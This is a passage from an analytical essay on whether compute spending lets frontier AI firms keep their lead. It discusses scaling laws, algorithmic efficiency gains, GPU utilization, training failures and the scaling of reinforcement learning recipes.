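The difference in error peaks after a little over three years and then declines. With the lower α of 0.057, Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about ten years. The lag keeps growing by nearly six months every year, so the leader's advantage eventually shrinks when measured in error but not when measured in time.

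The spending column soon becomes unrealistic, since $110 trillion is about a year's output of the world economy. This does not weaken the argument, because a leader that stops increasing its spending gives the meek developer a better chance. The paper also tests a case where spending stops growing after five years, and the difference in error barely changes.

A more serious problem with applying this to leading AI firms is that they are all raising their budgets. If two firms' compute grows at the same rate and one always has seven times as much, the smaller firm's reducible error is always 7^0.155, or 1.35, times the larger firm's. The absolute difference still shrinks as both errors fall, but the smaller firm stays the same number of months behind.

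The argument also depends on everyone getting the improvements in algorithms. A frontier firm may keep its best methods or data secret, which would slow the meek developer down. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same three researchers and others, accepts this but argues that the meek developer still catches up in the long run as long as some progress is shared. That may be true, but eventually catching up is little help to a firm trying to compete next year.

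Gundlach and colleagues looked for convergence in real models and found mixed evidence. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (pieces of text) had come much closer to the best models. But when the researchers grouped models by size, as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. Developers can improve cheap models a lot by training them on the outputs of expensive ones, a method called distillation, so the first result is better evidence about the cost of using AI than about the cost of reaching the frontier.

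They are also unsure whether their argument covers newer kinds of training. It works best for a model that imitates a fixed body of human text, where there is only so much to learn. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, can teach skills that are not in the text. Small differences may also matter a lot when AI systems compete, because each side looks for situations that the other handles badly.

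### Small errors and long tasks

Fogelson and colleagues show that whether the gap between two developers closes depends on what we measure. The gap eventually closes on any score with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test, because both developers approach the same maximum. It usually persists on other scores. They prove that, under mild conditions, the gap in a score without a maximum can close only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

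The length of task a model can complete has no obvious maximum. Suppose a task consists of n steps, the model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is (1 − ε)^n. The longest task the model completes half the time therefore has about 0.69/ε steps, so halving the error rate doubles that length.

| | Weaker model's error per step | Stronger model's error per step | Difference in error | Weaker model's task length | Stronger model's task length |
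|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 points | 69 steps | 138 steps |
| Later | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.08 points | 693 steps | 3,465 steps |

In this invented example, the difference in error shrinks by more than four-fifths, while the difference in task length grows from 69 steps to almost 2,800. By the later date, the difference between the models would be barely noticeable to someone who checks the work every few steps, but obvious to someone who wants to hand over a whole project.

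Real work is more forgiving than this, because a model can often notice a mistake and correct it. But there is evidence that the tasks models can complete have lengthened faster than the loss formula alone would suggest. The evaluator METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. Fogelson and colleagues use a trend in which this length doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold per year. If errors per step fell only as fast as reducible loss, with α at 0.155 and effective compute growing 14-fold per year, the length would grow only 1.5-fold per year. Either errors on real tasks fall faster than errors in predicting text, or something else, such as training models to reason, has made models better at long tasks. In either case, loss is a poor guide to what a customer gets from a stronger model.

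Fogelson and colleagues also extend METR's trend to a frontier developer and a meek one that both start level with GPT-4 in 2023. Their assumptions imply that by 2033 the meek developer's model would succeed at 97% of one-hour tasks, against almost 100% for the frontier model, but the frontier model could handle tasks about 200 times as long. They present these results as illustrations, not forecasts.

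Which of these measures matters depends on the customer. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so someone who wants an unbeatable opponent has no reason to pay for a stronger engine, but someone entering an engine tournament does. Likewise, if a contract goes to whichever model scores highest, the frontier developer can win it every time by a tiny margin. Under the scaling law, the firm with more effective compute always has the lower loss, so diminishing returns don't change the order of the firms. They do make it easier to upset, because a 1.4% margin in loss could disappear through one bad batch of data or a fault in a training run.

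## Finding a method that scales

Sutton argues that researchers should stop building subject knowledge into their programs, but they can still think about which methods will make good use of more compute. Researchers who accept the bitter lesson can therefore still decide which firm leads, if they find such a method before other firms do.

Sutton's later remarks fit this reading. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that tuning by human researchers works but scales much worse than compute, so researchers should want techniques that exploit compute. Sutton agreed. He also said that when today's networks generalise well, applying what they learned in one situation to another, it is because people tried different things until something worked. In his view, nothing in the standard training procedure makes networks generalise well.

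### Knowledge of a subject and insight into methods

It is often unclear whether a design contains knowledge of a subject or insight into computation. One test, which Sutton does not offer himself, is whether the design's efficiency multiplier shrinks or grows as compute increases. If it shrinks, the design was probably supplying something that a program could learn for itself with more data and compute. If it grows, the design is a scale-dependent innovation, which is what Sutton recommends researchers look for.

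Convolution was a scalable architecture in 2012, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020) gives it as an example of one, but vision transformers overtook it once they had enough data. AlexNet ran on two graphics processors (GPUs) in 2012, and a network without convolution would have needed far more. A lab would have lost by rejecting convolution on principle then, or by still insisting on it when budgets were thousands of times larger.

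The choice of design can still matter at large scale. Branwen (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, suspected that it might not, writing of attention, convolution and simpler networks that "it all washes out at scale". But a note added in 2025 concedes that the simplest networks have remained distinctly inferior and that nobody uses them in practice.

The Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is an easier case. It replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. A Transformer compares all the words in a passage with each other, using an operation called attention, and can train on the whole passage at once. The design contains almost no built-in knowledge of grammar, and the vision transformers that overtook convolution use it too. Its advantage is largely computational. Branwen notes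 that large sequential networks such as LSTMs cost much more to train and are harder to spread across many machines.

Human text is harder to classify. It contains human knowledge about every subject, but developers can keep adding more of it, so it works like part of a general method until the supply runs out. After that, adding compute improves models less.

### Where the efficiency gains came from

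If insight into methods matters, it should show up in the history of AI efficiency. In 2024 Anson Ho and others estimated that better algorithms had made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible. (The team includes all three authors of *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*.)

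They began with ablations, experiments that change one component of a model at a time. In a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers), they replaced components with older or alternative ones and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Improvement | Efficiency multiplier |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers inside the network before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
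| A newer rule for adjusting the network during training (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67 |
| A newer way of representing the order of words | 1.44 |
| A newer function inside each layer (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05 |

These gains are modest, and their combined effect is smaller than the product of their separate effects. The separate effects of four of the changes made to the Transformer since 2017 implied a combined multiplier of 3.55, but the measured figure was 1.33. For the whole change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the separate effects implied 21.7, and the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a real Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, and a tester would then overrate the modern engine.

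The researchers added multipliers estimated in other research for improvements they could not easily test: 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which run only part of the network for each piece of text), 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the total multiplier to about 76, which left a factor of 290 between what they could account for at small scale and the estimate of 22,000.

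They then ran a scaling comparison to see whether the missing gains appear only at larger scales. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and fitted the scaling formula to each series with a floor of 1.9. The exponent was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's error fell faster as compute grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the reducible error down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. They estimate a gap of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels.

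The later refinements, by contrast, barely changed the exponent. When the researchers reversed four of them at once, it fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. A refinement that gives the same multiplier at every scale helps a small lab as much as a large one, whereas the switch from LSTMs helped labs with the largest budgets most.

The other scale-dependent innovation is a better way to divide compute between a bigger model and more training data. OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, known as Kaplan scaling after their first author, recommended putting most extra compute into size. Given ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Researchers have since traced OpenAI's error partly to the small size of the models in its study. The two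 methods perform similarly at the scales Kaplan tested, but Chinchilla's advantage grows above them. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive gives Chinchilla scaling a multiplier of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about 7 at 10^23.

Chinchilla is perhaps the clearest example of insight into methods, because its finding has nothing to do with language. The researchers kept the same network design and kind of data but found a better ratio of training data to model size. A developer who knew that ratio could train an equally capable model for a fraction of the cost.

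Gundlach and colleagues get a total multiplier of about 3,360 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. On a log scale, which suits factors that multiply, the two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct and a little over 70% of the full 22,000.

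### How much weight the finding can bear

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, while OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, discussing an earlier version of the paper, described it as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude of compute. Over that distance, a small inaccuracy in the exponents has a large effect. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the measured error at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total multiplier ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two innovations still accounted for most of the gains, so the ranking of innovations is more secure than the estimate of the total gain.

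The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and little time learning how to scale LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. The paper includes no experiments on data, which Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, identify as the main source of progress. They combined model recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a multiplier of 12.0, and better model recipes 3.7.

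The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Patel and Han start from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the switch to the Transformer, the largest item in Gundlach and colleagues' account. Their small figure for model recipes agrees with the finding that refinements since 2017 have added little. The two studies do differ on data, where Gundlach and colleagues treat a multiplier of 3 as the upper limit and leave it out of their main total.

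Better data may matter less at the frontier than in small experiments. Patel and Han note that a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, whereas a large one can absorb almost anything useful. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study that found filtering helps when compute is scarce, but no filtering works best when there is enough compute. If that holds, filtering would count, by the test above, as human knowledge that more compute replaces.

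Epoch AI, however, observes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do. It concludes that both factors played an important part. That seems right, and it means the 88% figure is too high as a description of all progress. There may also be more than two scale-dependent innovations. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold advantage at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold advantage at only 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but neither supports a constant multiplier of 2.

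### Who gains from a better method

The finding supports the case for researchers, because a firm that missed the Transformer could not have made up for it with many small refinements. At the compute levels of 2017, a firm still training LSTMs would have needed about 77 times its rival's budget to keep up.

The same published discovery helped firms that could run it on a large cluster far more than it helped others, which also supports the case for compute. According to Gundlach and colleagues, someone training with 10^16 FLOP may have gained only about 20-fold from better algorithms over a decade in which Moore's law alone would have given 32-fold. Developers at the largest scales gained thousands-fold from better algorithms.

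An invented example shows both effects. Suppose an old and a new method give the same reducible error at some reference scale, and that as compute grows the error falls with an exponent of 0.04 for the old method and 0.05 for the new one. A large firm uses the old method. A small firm has the new method and a tenth of the compute. Let x be the large firm's budget as a multiple of the reference scale, and take the error at that scale as 1. The large firm's error is then x^(−0.04) and the small firm's is (x/10)^(−0.05). The small firm is ahead when:

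(x/10)^0.05 > x^0.04

Taking logarithms to base 10 gives 0.05 × (log x − 1) > 0.04 × log x, which simplifies to log x > 5. So the small firm moves ahead once its rival's budget passes 100,000 times the reference scale.

| Large firm's budget (reference scale = 1) | Large firm's error, old method | Small firm's error, new method | Large firm's error if it adopts the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.759 | 0.794 | 0.708 |
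| 100,000 | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.562 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.525 | 0.501 | 0.447 |

Even when the large firm's budget is 10 million times the reference scale, the small firm's error is less than 5% lower than the large firm's. If the large firm then adopts the new method, its error drops to 11% below the small firm's.

With the exponents measured for LSTMs and Transformers, which are further apart, a firm with a tenth of the compute would move ahead much sooner, at about 3,800 times the scale where the methods tie. Below that tie the new method is worse, so a researcher who tried it only on a tiny model would probably throw it away. (How much compute a firm needs to make such discoveries is a separate question.)

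A large firm may also find the method independently. Forethought argues that scale-dependent innovations become more obvious as compute grows. If nobody had invented the Transformer yet, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it. On this argument, a firm needs less judgement to spot a good method once it has more compute, so a small firm with unusual insight has limited time to use it.

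The finding also changes how to interpret the lead times calculated earlier, which assumed that every firm's efficiency improves at the same annual rate. If part of the measured improvement comes from running existing methods at larger scales, a firm whose budget stays flat will not get that part. In an extreme example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of growing mixture-of-experts models improves in efficiency by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers, because its efficiency multiplier over Transformers stays at 2. A firm can therefore report rapid algorithmic progress against an old baseline just by scaling up an existing method.

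### Whether language models are the lasting method

A firm with a method that scales still has to worry that a better one will replace it. In his interview with Patel, Sutton called it an interesting question whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. He said they use massive amounts of computation but also rely on a great deal of human knowledge, and can scale only "up to the limits of the Internet". He expects systems that learn from experience, by acting and seeing what happens, to perform much better. If he is right, language models would be another approach that relied on human knowledge and felt good for a while, but lost to a better method.

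Sutton also objects that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, not what will happen in the world as a result. He argues that it has no goal that makes one answer right and another wrong, and that it doesn't adjust when something unexpected happens while people are using it. An employee becomes useful by learning about a particular company and its clients, and Sutton thinks the world is far too big for a developer to teach a model all of that in advance.

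Patel agrees that most future compute will go into learning from experience, but he thinks language models are a good place to start, because a model that has first imitated people gets some answers right and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. He mentioned models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a program can calculate the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to discover how the physical world behaves. He granted that starting from human knowledge need not be a mistake in principle, but said that "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad" because people become locked into the approach.

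The history of Go supports Sutton's view of which methods prove best in the end and Patel's view of who succeeds first. AlphaGo Zero was the better program, but AlphaGo, which started from human games, had already beaten Lee Sedol. The combination Patel defends has done well since then. Patel and Han note that many of the gains in AI over the two years to September 2026 came from reinforcement learning, which developers generally apply to a model already trained on human text. This does not refute Sutton, who gave no date for his prediction, but a firm that abandoned language models on his advice in 2025 would have missed those gains.

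The disagreement matters to firms that have bought compute for the present method. If Sutton is right, their chips should keep much of their value, since he expects learning from experience to use computation even more effectively. Their text collections, training recipes and finished models would lose value, as would many of the practice tasks they have paid for. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build simulated tasks to teach models skills such as using a web browser or Excel. If a learner as flexible as a person is close, he writes, this approach is "doomed". A newcomer with the new method could then lead until the established firms copied it and ran it on their larger clusters. They would fail to do so only if, as Sutton fears, they were too committed to language models to change.

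If Patel is right about the starting point, the next method will be built on today's best models. The established firms would still benefit from both their chips and their earlier training runs, while a newcomer would have to build or obtain a strong language model before it could make much use of its better idea. Patel's view is therefore much more favourable to the firms that already lead.

### Conviction, timing and new ideas

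A firm can find a method that scales and still fall behind if it doesn't act on it. Google had the Transformer first, but OpenAI used it to build GPT-3. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen argues that Google's two AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, had the hardware, budgets and people but did not believe in scaling. He says Google Brain was too focused on practical products such as Google Translate. DeepMind, in his account, thought that researchers would have to invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one, and would scale up each part only once it worked. Branwen wrote that these rivals lacked "the courage of their convictions", which no amount of money or GPUs could supply.

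The costs support this account. GPT-3 took about $5 million of computing to train, and it used only about twice as much compute as OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. A lack of money therefore cannot explain why DeepMind did not build GPT-3. But Branwen was inferring from outside what these firms believed, and other explanations are possible.

OpenAI needed the right method as well as conviction. Branwen thought that older sequential networks would probably have worked as well as transformers, given more compute. The extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues implies that an LSTM, one such network, needs at least 352 times as much. At that ratio, a $5 million training run would cost about $1.8 billion, which OpenAI could not have raised in 2020.

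Conviction about scaling did not stay scarce either. In 2020 Branwen doubted that GPT-3 would start an arms race. Two years later, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* described DeepMind and Google Brain as prioritising scaling and Facebook as releasing a large model of its own, and called scale "merely entry-stakes". Rivals can adopt a belief, like a method, once someone else has shown that it works. OpenAI gained a head start by betting early, but it could not stop others from making the same bet with more money.

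Adopting a scalable method too early can be as harmful as adopting it too late. Branwen describes older papers that had the right idea, such as training one model on several kinds of data, but lost to convolutional networks with a few adjustments because they lacked the data and compute to make it work. Hyung Won Chung, an AI researcher who has worked at Google and OpenAI, has concluded from such cases that researchers should add the structure a model needs at the current level of compute and data, then remove it when it starts to limit the model. Convolution and AlphaGo's human games both fit this rule. The rule implies that a firm's best method depends on its budget. A firm with ten times its rival's compute should probably remove a given piece of structure sooner, and the rival would be wrong to do the same straight away.

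Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025) that firms needed new ideas again. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling because they knew that more data and compute would give them a better model, whereas research might give them nothing. But text for pre-training is finite, and he doubted that 100 times more scale would transform everything. He expected a return to research, "just with big computers".

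Sutskever argued that scaling had led everyone to do the same thing, which left "more companies than ideas". He also argued that the important ideas had not needed the largest computers of their day, since the Transformer's inventors used no more than 64 GPUs for any one experiment. Patel objected that the Transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever has an interest in the argument, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, much less than its biggest rivals. The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

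Sutskever also accepted that more compute helps a firm that wants to build the best system, especially when everyone works within the same paradigm. So his complaint that firms have all been doing the same thing is a reason to expect the firm with the most compute to lead until another finds a better method.

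## Making a method work at full scale

A firm that has chosen a method that scales, whether its own or a published one, still has to train a good model on thousands of chips. Chips sit idle, machines break, training goes wrong partway through, and settings that suited a small model turn out to be bad for a large one. The argument that the biggest buyer of compute leads assumes that a firm with enough money can put its compute to use despite these problems.

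### Keeping the chips busy

Utilization is the share of the chips' maximum speed that goes into calculations the model needs. It determines how much compute a firm gets from its chips:

Training compute = number of chips × maximum speed × running time × utilization

An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations per second, so 100,000 of them could do 7.8 × 10^26 in 90 days if they were never idle. In practice, firms get far less. In The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, a researcher at a rival of xAI says most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to get utilization above 40%. xAI had around 500,000 Nvidia chips and a utilization of about 11%, according to a person who had seen an internal memo.

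| Utilization | Compute from 100,000 chips in 90 days | Chips needed to do 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 |
| 25% | 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 160,000 |
| 11% | 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 364,000 |

At 11% utilization, xAI's 500,000 chips would do only as much work as 138,000 chips at 40%. By the lag formula, this 3.6-fold difference in compute amounts to a lag of nearly six months if compute grows fivefold and efficiency triples each year, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. But xAI's large training runs may not have been this inefficient. The Information attributes low utilization partly to quiet periods between runs, when researchers study the results and decide what to do next. If the 11% is an average that includes idle chips, utilization during the runs was higher.

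Even during a run, chips wait for data from memory and from each other. They usually have to combine their results at every training step, so the slowest chip holds up the rest. Mixture-of-experts models send each piece of text to only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, which sit on different chips. If too much text goes to one expert, the chips that hold the others have little to do.

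DeepSeek tackled this in DeepSeek-V3, its 2024 model, by continually adjusting a bias in the scores that assign text to experts, to even out the load. It also limited how many machines could receive the same piece of text, to reduce traffic between them. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the firm reports that it kept the bias adjustment but dropped the limit and reorganised how the chips share the work. It also wrote software that lets the chips calculate, exchange data and read memory at the same time.

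Utilization can change which of two designs is better. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares several mixture-of-experts models. For most of the run, up to about 10^22 FLOP, one model needed fewer FLOP than another to reach the same loss. When the comparison counted the chips' full capacity during the run, including the unused part, the other model was ahead in the later stages. A firm that counts only FLOP can therefore misjudge an efficiency multiplier. Suppose a new design needs 1.3 times less computation but runs at 30% utilization instead of 40%. Its real multiplier is 1.3 × 0.75, or about 0.98, so the old design is slightly better.

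### Broken machines and unstable training

Failures become more frequent as a cluster grows. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 2,048 chips has a failure about every 21 hours, and a cluster of 100,000 has one every 26 minutes. Suppose each failure wipes out the five minutes of work done since the model was last saved, and restarting takes another five minutes. The small cluster then loses less than 1% of its time, and the large one loses about a third. A recovery procedure that is good enough for a small lab could therefore be far too slow for a frontier lab.

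*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes how one team handled failures on Aurora, an American supercomputer. The team started each run with spare machines, and when a machine crashed, the software restarted the run with a spare in its place. Some faulty machines are harder to spot because they keep running but produce invalid numbers. The invalid numbers can spread through the whole model and into the saved copies, leaving no sound copy to restart from. The software therefore checked every machine's results for invalid numbers and stopped the run when it found any.

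Training can also become unstable even when all the machines are working. The usual symptom is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's error. DeepSeek had this problem with its larger V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens. Engineers could go back to an earlier copy of the model, but the spikes returned. They traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, and the process of assigning text to experts seemed to make the problem worse.

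DeepSeek found two remedies. The first assigns text to experts using a slightly older copy of the network, which breaks the feedback between the two. This slows training by about 20%, so the software switches it on only after a spike and switches it off again later. The second caps certain values inside the network at 10. Both worked without making the model worse, but DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why.

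DeepSeek-V4 also shows how a promising idea can fail to scale. Hyper-connections carry several parallel streams of information between a network's layers instead of one, and had improved models in earlier research. When DeepSeek stacked many such layers, training often became unstable. The larger V4 model has 61 layers, and a signal that grew by 10% at each one would end up over 300 times as large. DeepSeek constrained the mixing between streams so that it could not amplify the signal, and rewrote its software until the extra streams made the affected stage of training take only 6.7% longer. A lab that had tried the original version at full size might well have concluded that the idea was bad.

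Better monitoring can catch such problems early. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another mixture-of-experts model, describes a run with only one loss spike. Its developers tracked the state of individual experts, because an expert could stop contributing even when the amount of text it received looked normal.

### What small runs can predict

Trying hundreds of settings on a full-sized model would cost too much, so researchers try them on small ones. One of the most important settings is the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each training step. If a setting's best value depends on the size of the model, or if the design that works best in small models is the wrong one at full size, the firm may find out only after it has paid for the large run.

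In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that small models mislead researchers mainly because they are hard to tune. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. An imprecise one appeared with 64 combinations, and it became accurate only with 256, far more than most researchers try.

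Larger models are less sensitive to the choice of training settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore include a good combination 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% of the time for the larger one. Lourie and colleagues recommend searching thoroughly on small models, then using simple rules to transfer the settings to larger ones. Their smallest models train in under an hour on one chip, so a university can do this too. They used the approach to test whether a Transformer should rescale its numbers before or after each block, a question that had taken the field years to settle. They found that rescaling before each block works better as models grow.

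The approach is limited to changes in the model while the data stays the same. Research on data, which may account for much of recent progress, probably needs other techniques. Lourie and colleagues also cite earlier work in which only 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale.

Firms have been predicting the results of large training runs for some years. Before it finished GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI forecast the model's performance from experiments that used 0.1% as much compute. Marin, an open research project that publishes its models and code, made a more recent forecast. The page for one of its models, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, reports that the team registered its prediction before a run of 10^23 FLOP. The prediction used 1/300 as much compute as the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. The team's training recipe includes a rule that lowers the learning rate as the amount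 of training text grows. The rule cuts the learning rate to about a fifth as the text increases from 2.5 billion tokens to the 600 billion used in the largest run.

The differences in loss between large models are so small that an error of 0.2% matters. By the loss formula used earlier, it is equivalent to about 9% more or less compute at 10^23 FLOP, and would be equivalent to about 30% at 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A prediction this precise is good enough to catch a badly designed run before a firm pays for it, but not to choose between two good designs at the frontier.

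### A study of reinforcement learning

Predictions like these concern pre-training. Reinforcement learning had no comparable method until Khatri, Madaan and colleagues searched for one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. The model attempted each problem 16 times, a program checked the answers, and training made successful reasoning more likely. The researchers then measured the pass rate, the share of correct attempts, on 1,000 problems held out of training.

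The pass rate rose slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. They described it with this formula:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

- R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of training.
- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the recipe approaches with unlimited compute.
- M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

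A recipe's speed depends on M and B. If two recipes have the same ceiling, a firm with the slower one can catch up by using more compute. If its recipe has a lower ceiling, extra compute cannot close the gap, at least with the same model and training problems.

Some apparently minor choices changed the ceiling. The chips that generate solutions use different software from the chips that update the model, so the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The choice of loss function, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model, also had a large effect. Most of the other choices mainly affected speed. One was to run both groups of chips at the same time instead of having them take turns.

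Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices, all of which already existed, into a recipe called ScaleRL. In their largest experiment, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the next 50,000. The curve had a ceiling of 0.645, whereas a power law, the type of formula used for pre-training, would have predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

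Some choices looked worse in short runs but were better in long ones. One version of ScaleRL let the model write up to about 14,000 tokens per solution, and another allowed 32,000. The longer solutions took more compute to generate, which slowed the early gains, but they raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. The table uses the researchers' fitted curves and an assumed starting pass rate of 30%.

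| GPU-hours | Pass rate with shorter solutions | Pass rate with longer solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 52% | 34% |
| 16,000 | 60% | 53% |
| 35,000 | 61% | 61% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

A researcher who stopped both runs at 4,000 GPU-hours would have seen the shorter solutions well ahead and wrongly chosen them for the large run. The same happened with batch size, the number of solutions the model learns from at each step. Small batches did better early, but larger ones overtook them. With small batches, results on outside tests also stopped improving while scores on the researchers' own problems were still rising, so a team that watched only its own scores could be misled.

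Other recipes failed outright. The one the study began with became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a version of DeepSeek's published recipe did so after about 6,000. Instability usually came with a rise in the share of solutions that hit the length limit before reaching an answer. When this share reached 10–15%, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention.

The evidence for this general formula is narrow. The comparisons mostly use one fairly small model and mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The researchers also built their own versions of other firms' recipes, which may not work as well as the originals. Their margin of error for the ceiling is 0.02, so the 0.035 gain from longer solutions is real but modest, while the 0.09 gain from more precise arithmetic is more convincing.

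### The cost of scaling the wrong recipe

In the table above, a firm using shorter solutions gains almost nothing by going from 35,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A firm with a ceiling of 0.52 is worse off. Under the same assumptions, ScaleRL reaches 0.52 in about 4,000 GPU-hours, and the firm will not exceed that score even with a hundred times as many. This is a real counterpart to the invented firm described earlier, whose score stayed at 60 whatever it spent.

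Like the invented firm, a firm with a poor recipe can recover by changing it, but it loses the compute it has already used and the time before it notices the problem. It can notice sooner by fitting a curve to each recipe's early results and comparing the ceilings the curves predict, as the study did, instead of choosing whichever recipe is ahead so far.

But such forecasts take a lot of compute. The study's longest run extended its curve by a factor of two, and a run with a larger model extended it by a factor of nearly three, compared with Marin's factor of 300 for pre-training. A firm may therefore have to complete a third or half of each run to find out which reinforcement learning recipe is better at full scale. A firm with 100,000 chips could get through the study's entire 400,000 GPU-hours in about four hours, but few universities could afford that much compute. Good judgement about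 recipes is valuable, but it is easier to acquire with plenty of compute for experiments.

More compute can also raise the ceiling. Scout, the larger, mixture-of-experts model, had a ceiling of 0.71 and outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, though it took more compute to pre-train. So a rich firm with a mediocre recipe and a bigger model could still beat a poorer firm with an excellent recipe.

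### Whether a rich firm can hire the skill

One could object that all this is routine engineering, and that a firm able to buy 100,000 chips can also hire people who know how to run them. If so, the need for this skill doesn't refute the claim that a firm can buy the lead, because the firm can buy the skill too.

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on 2,048 of Nvidia's new B300 chips, in clusters that another company managed, using a modified version of a publicly available training program. Arcee expected frequent failures because the chips were so new, so it designed its software to recover quickly. Some versions of the underlying software did not fully support the chips and later ones ran slowly on them, so Arcee's engineers tested versions until they found one that worked well. This is skilled work, but many good engineers could do it. Marin's forecast, DeepSeek's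 published remedies and ScaleRL's reliance on existing methods also suggest that much of the necessary knowledge is public.

But these open projects are much smaller than frontier runs. Marin's largest run used about 1/3,000 of the compute of a 3 × 10^26 FLOP run, and Arcee used about a fiftieth as many chips as xAI's original Colossus cluster. Success at that size doesn't prove that the same people could manage a cluster where something breaks every half hour. A firm also can't always hire someone who knows the answer. Khatri and colleagues found that one of the better loss functions sometimes made training collapse. Restarting from a saved copy fixed this on the small model but not on Scout. They looked for a bug but didn't find one.

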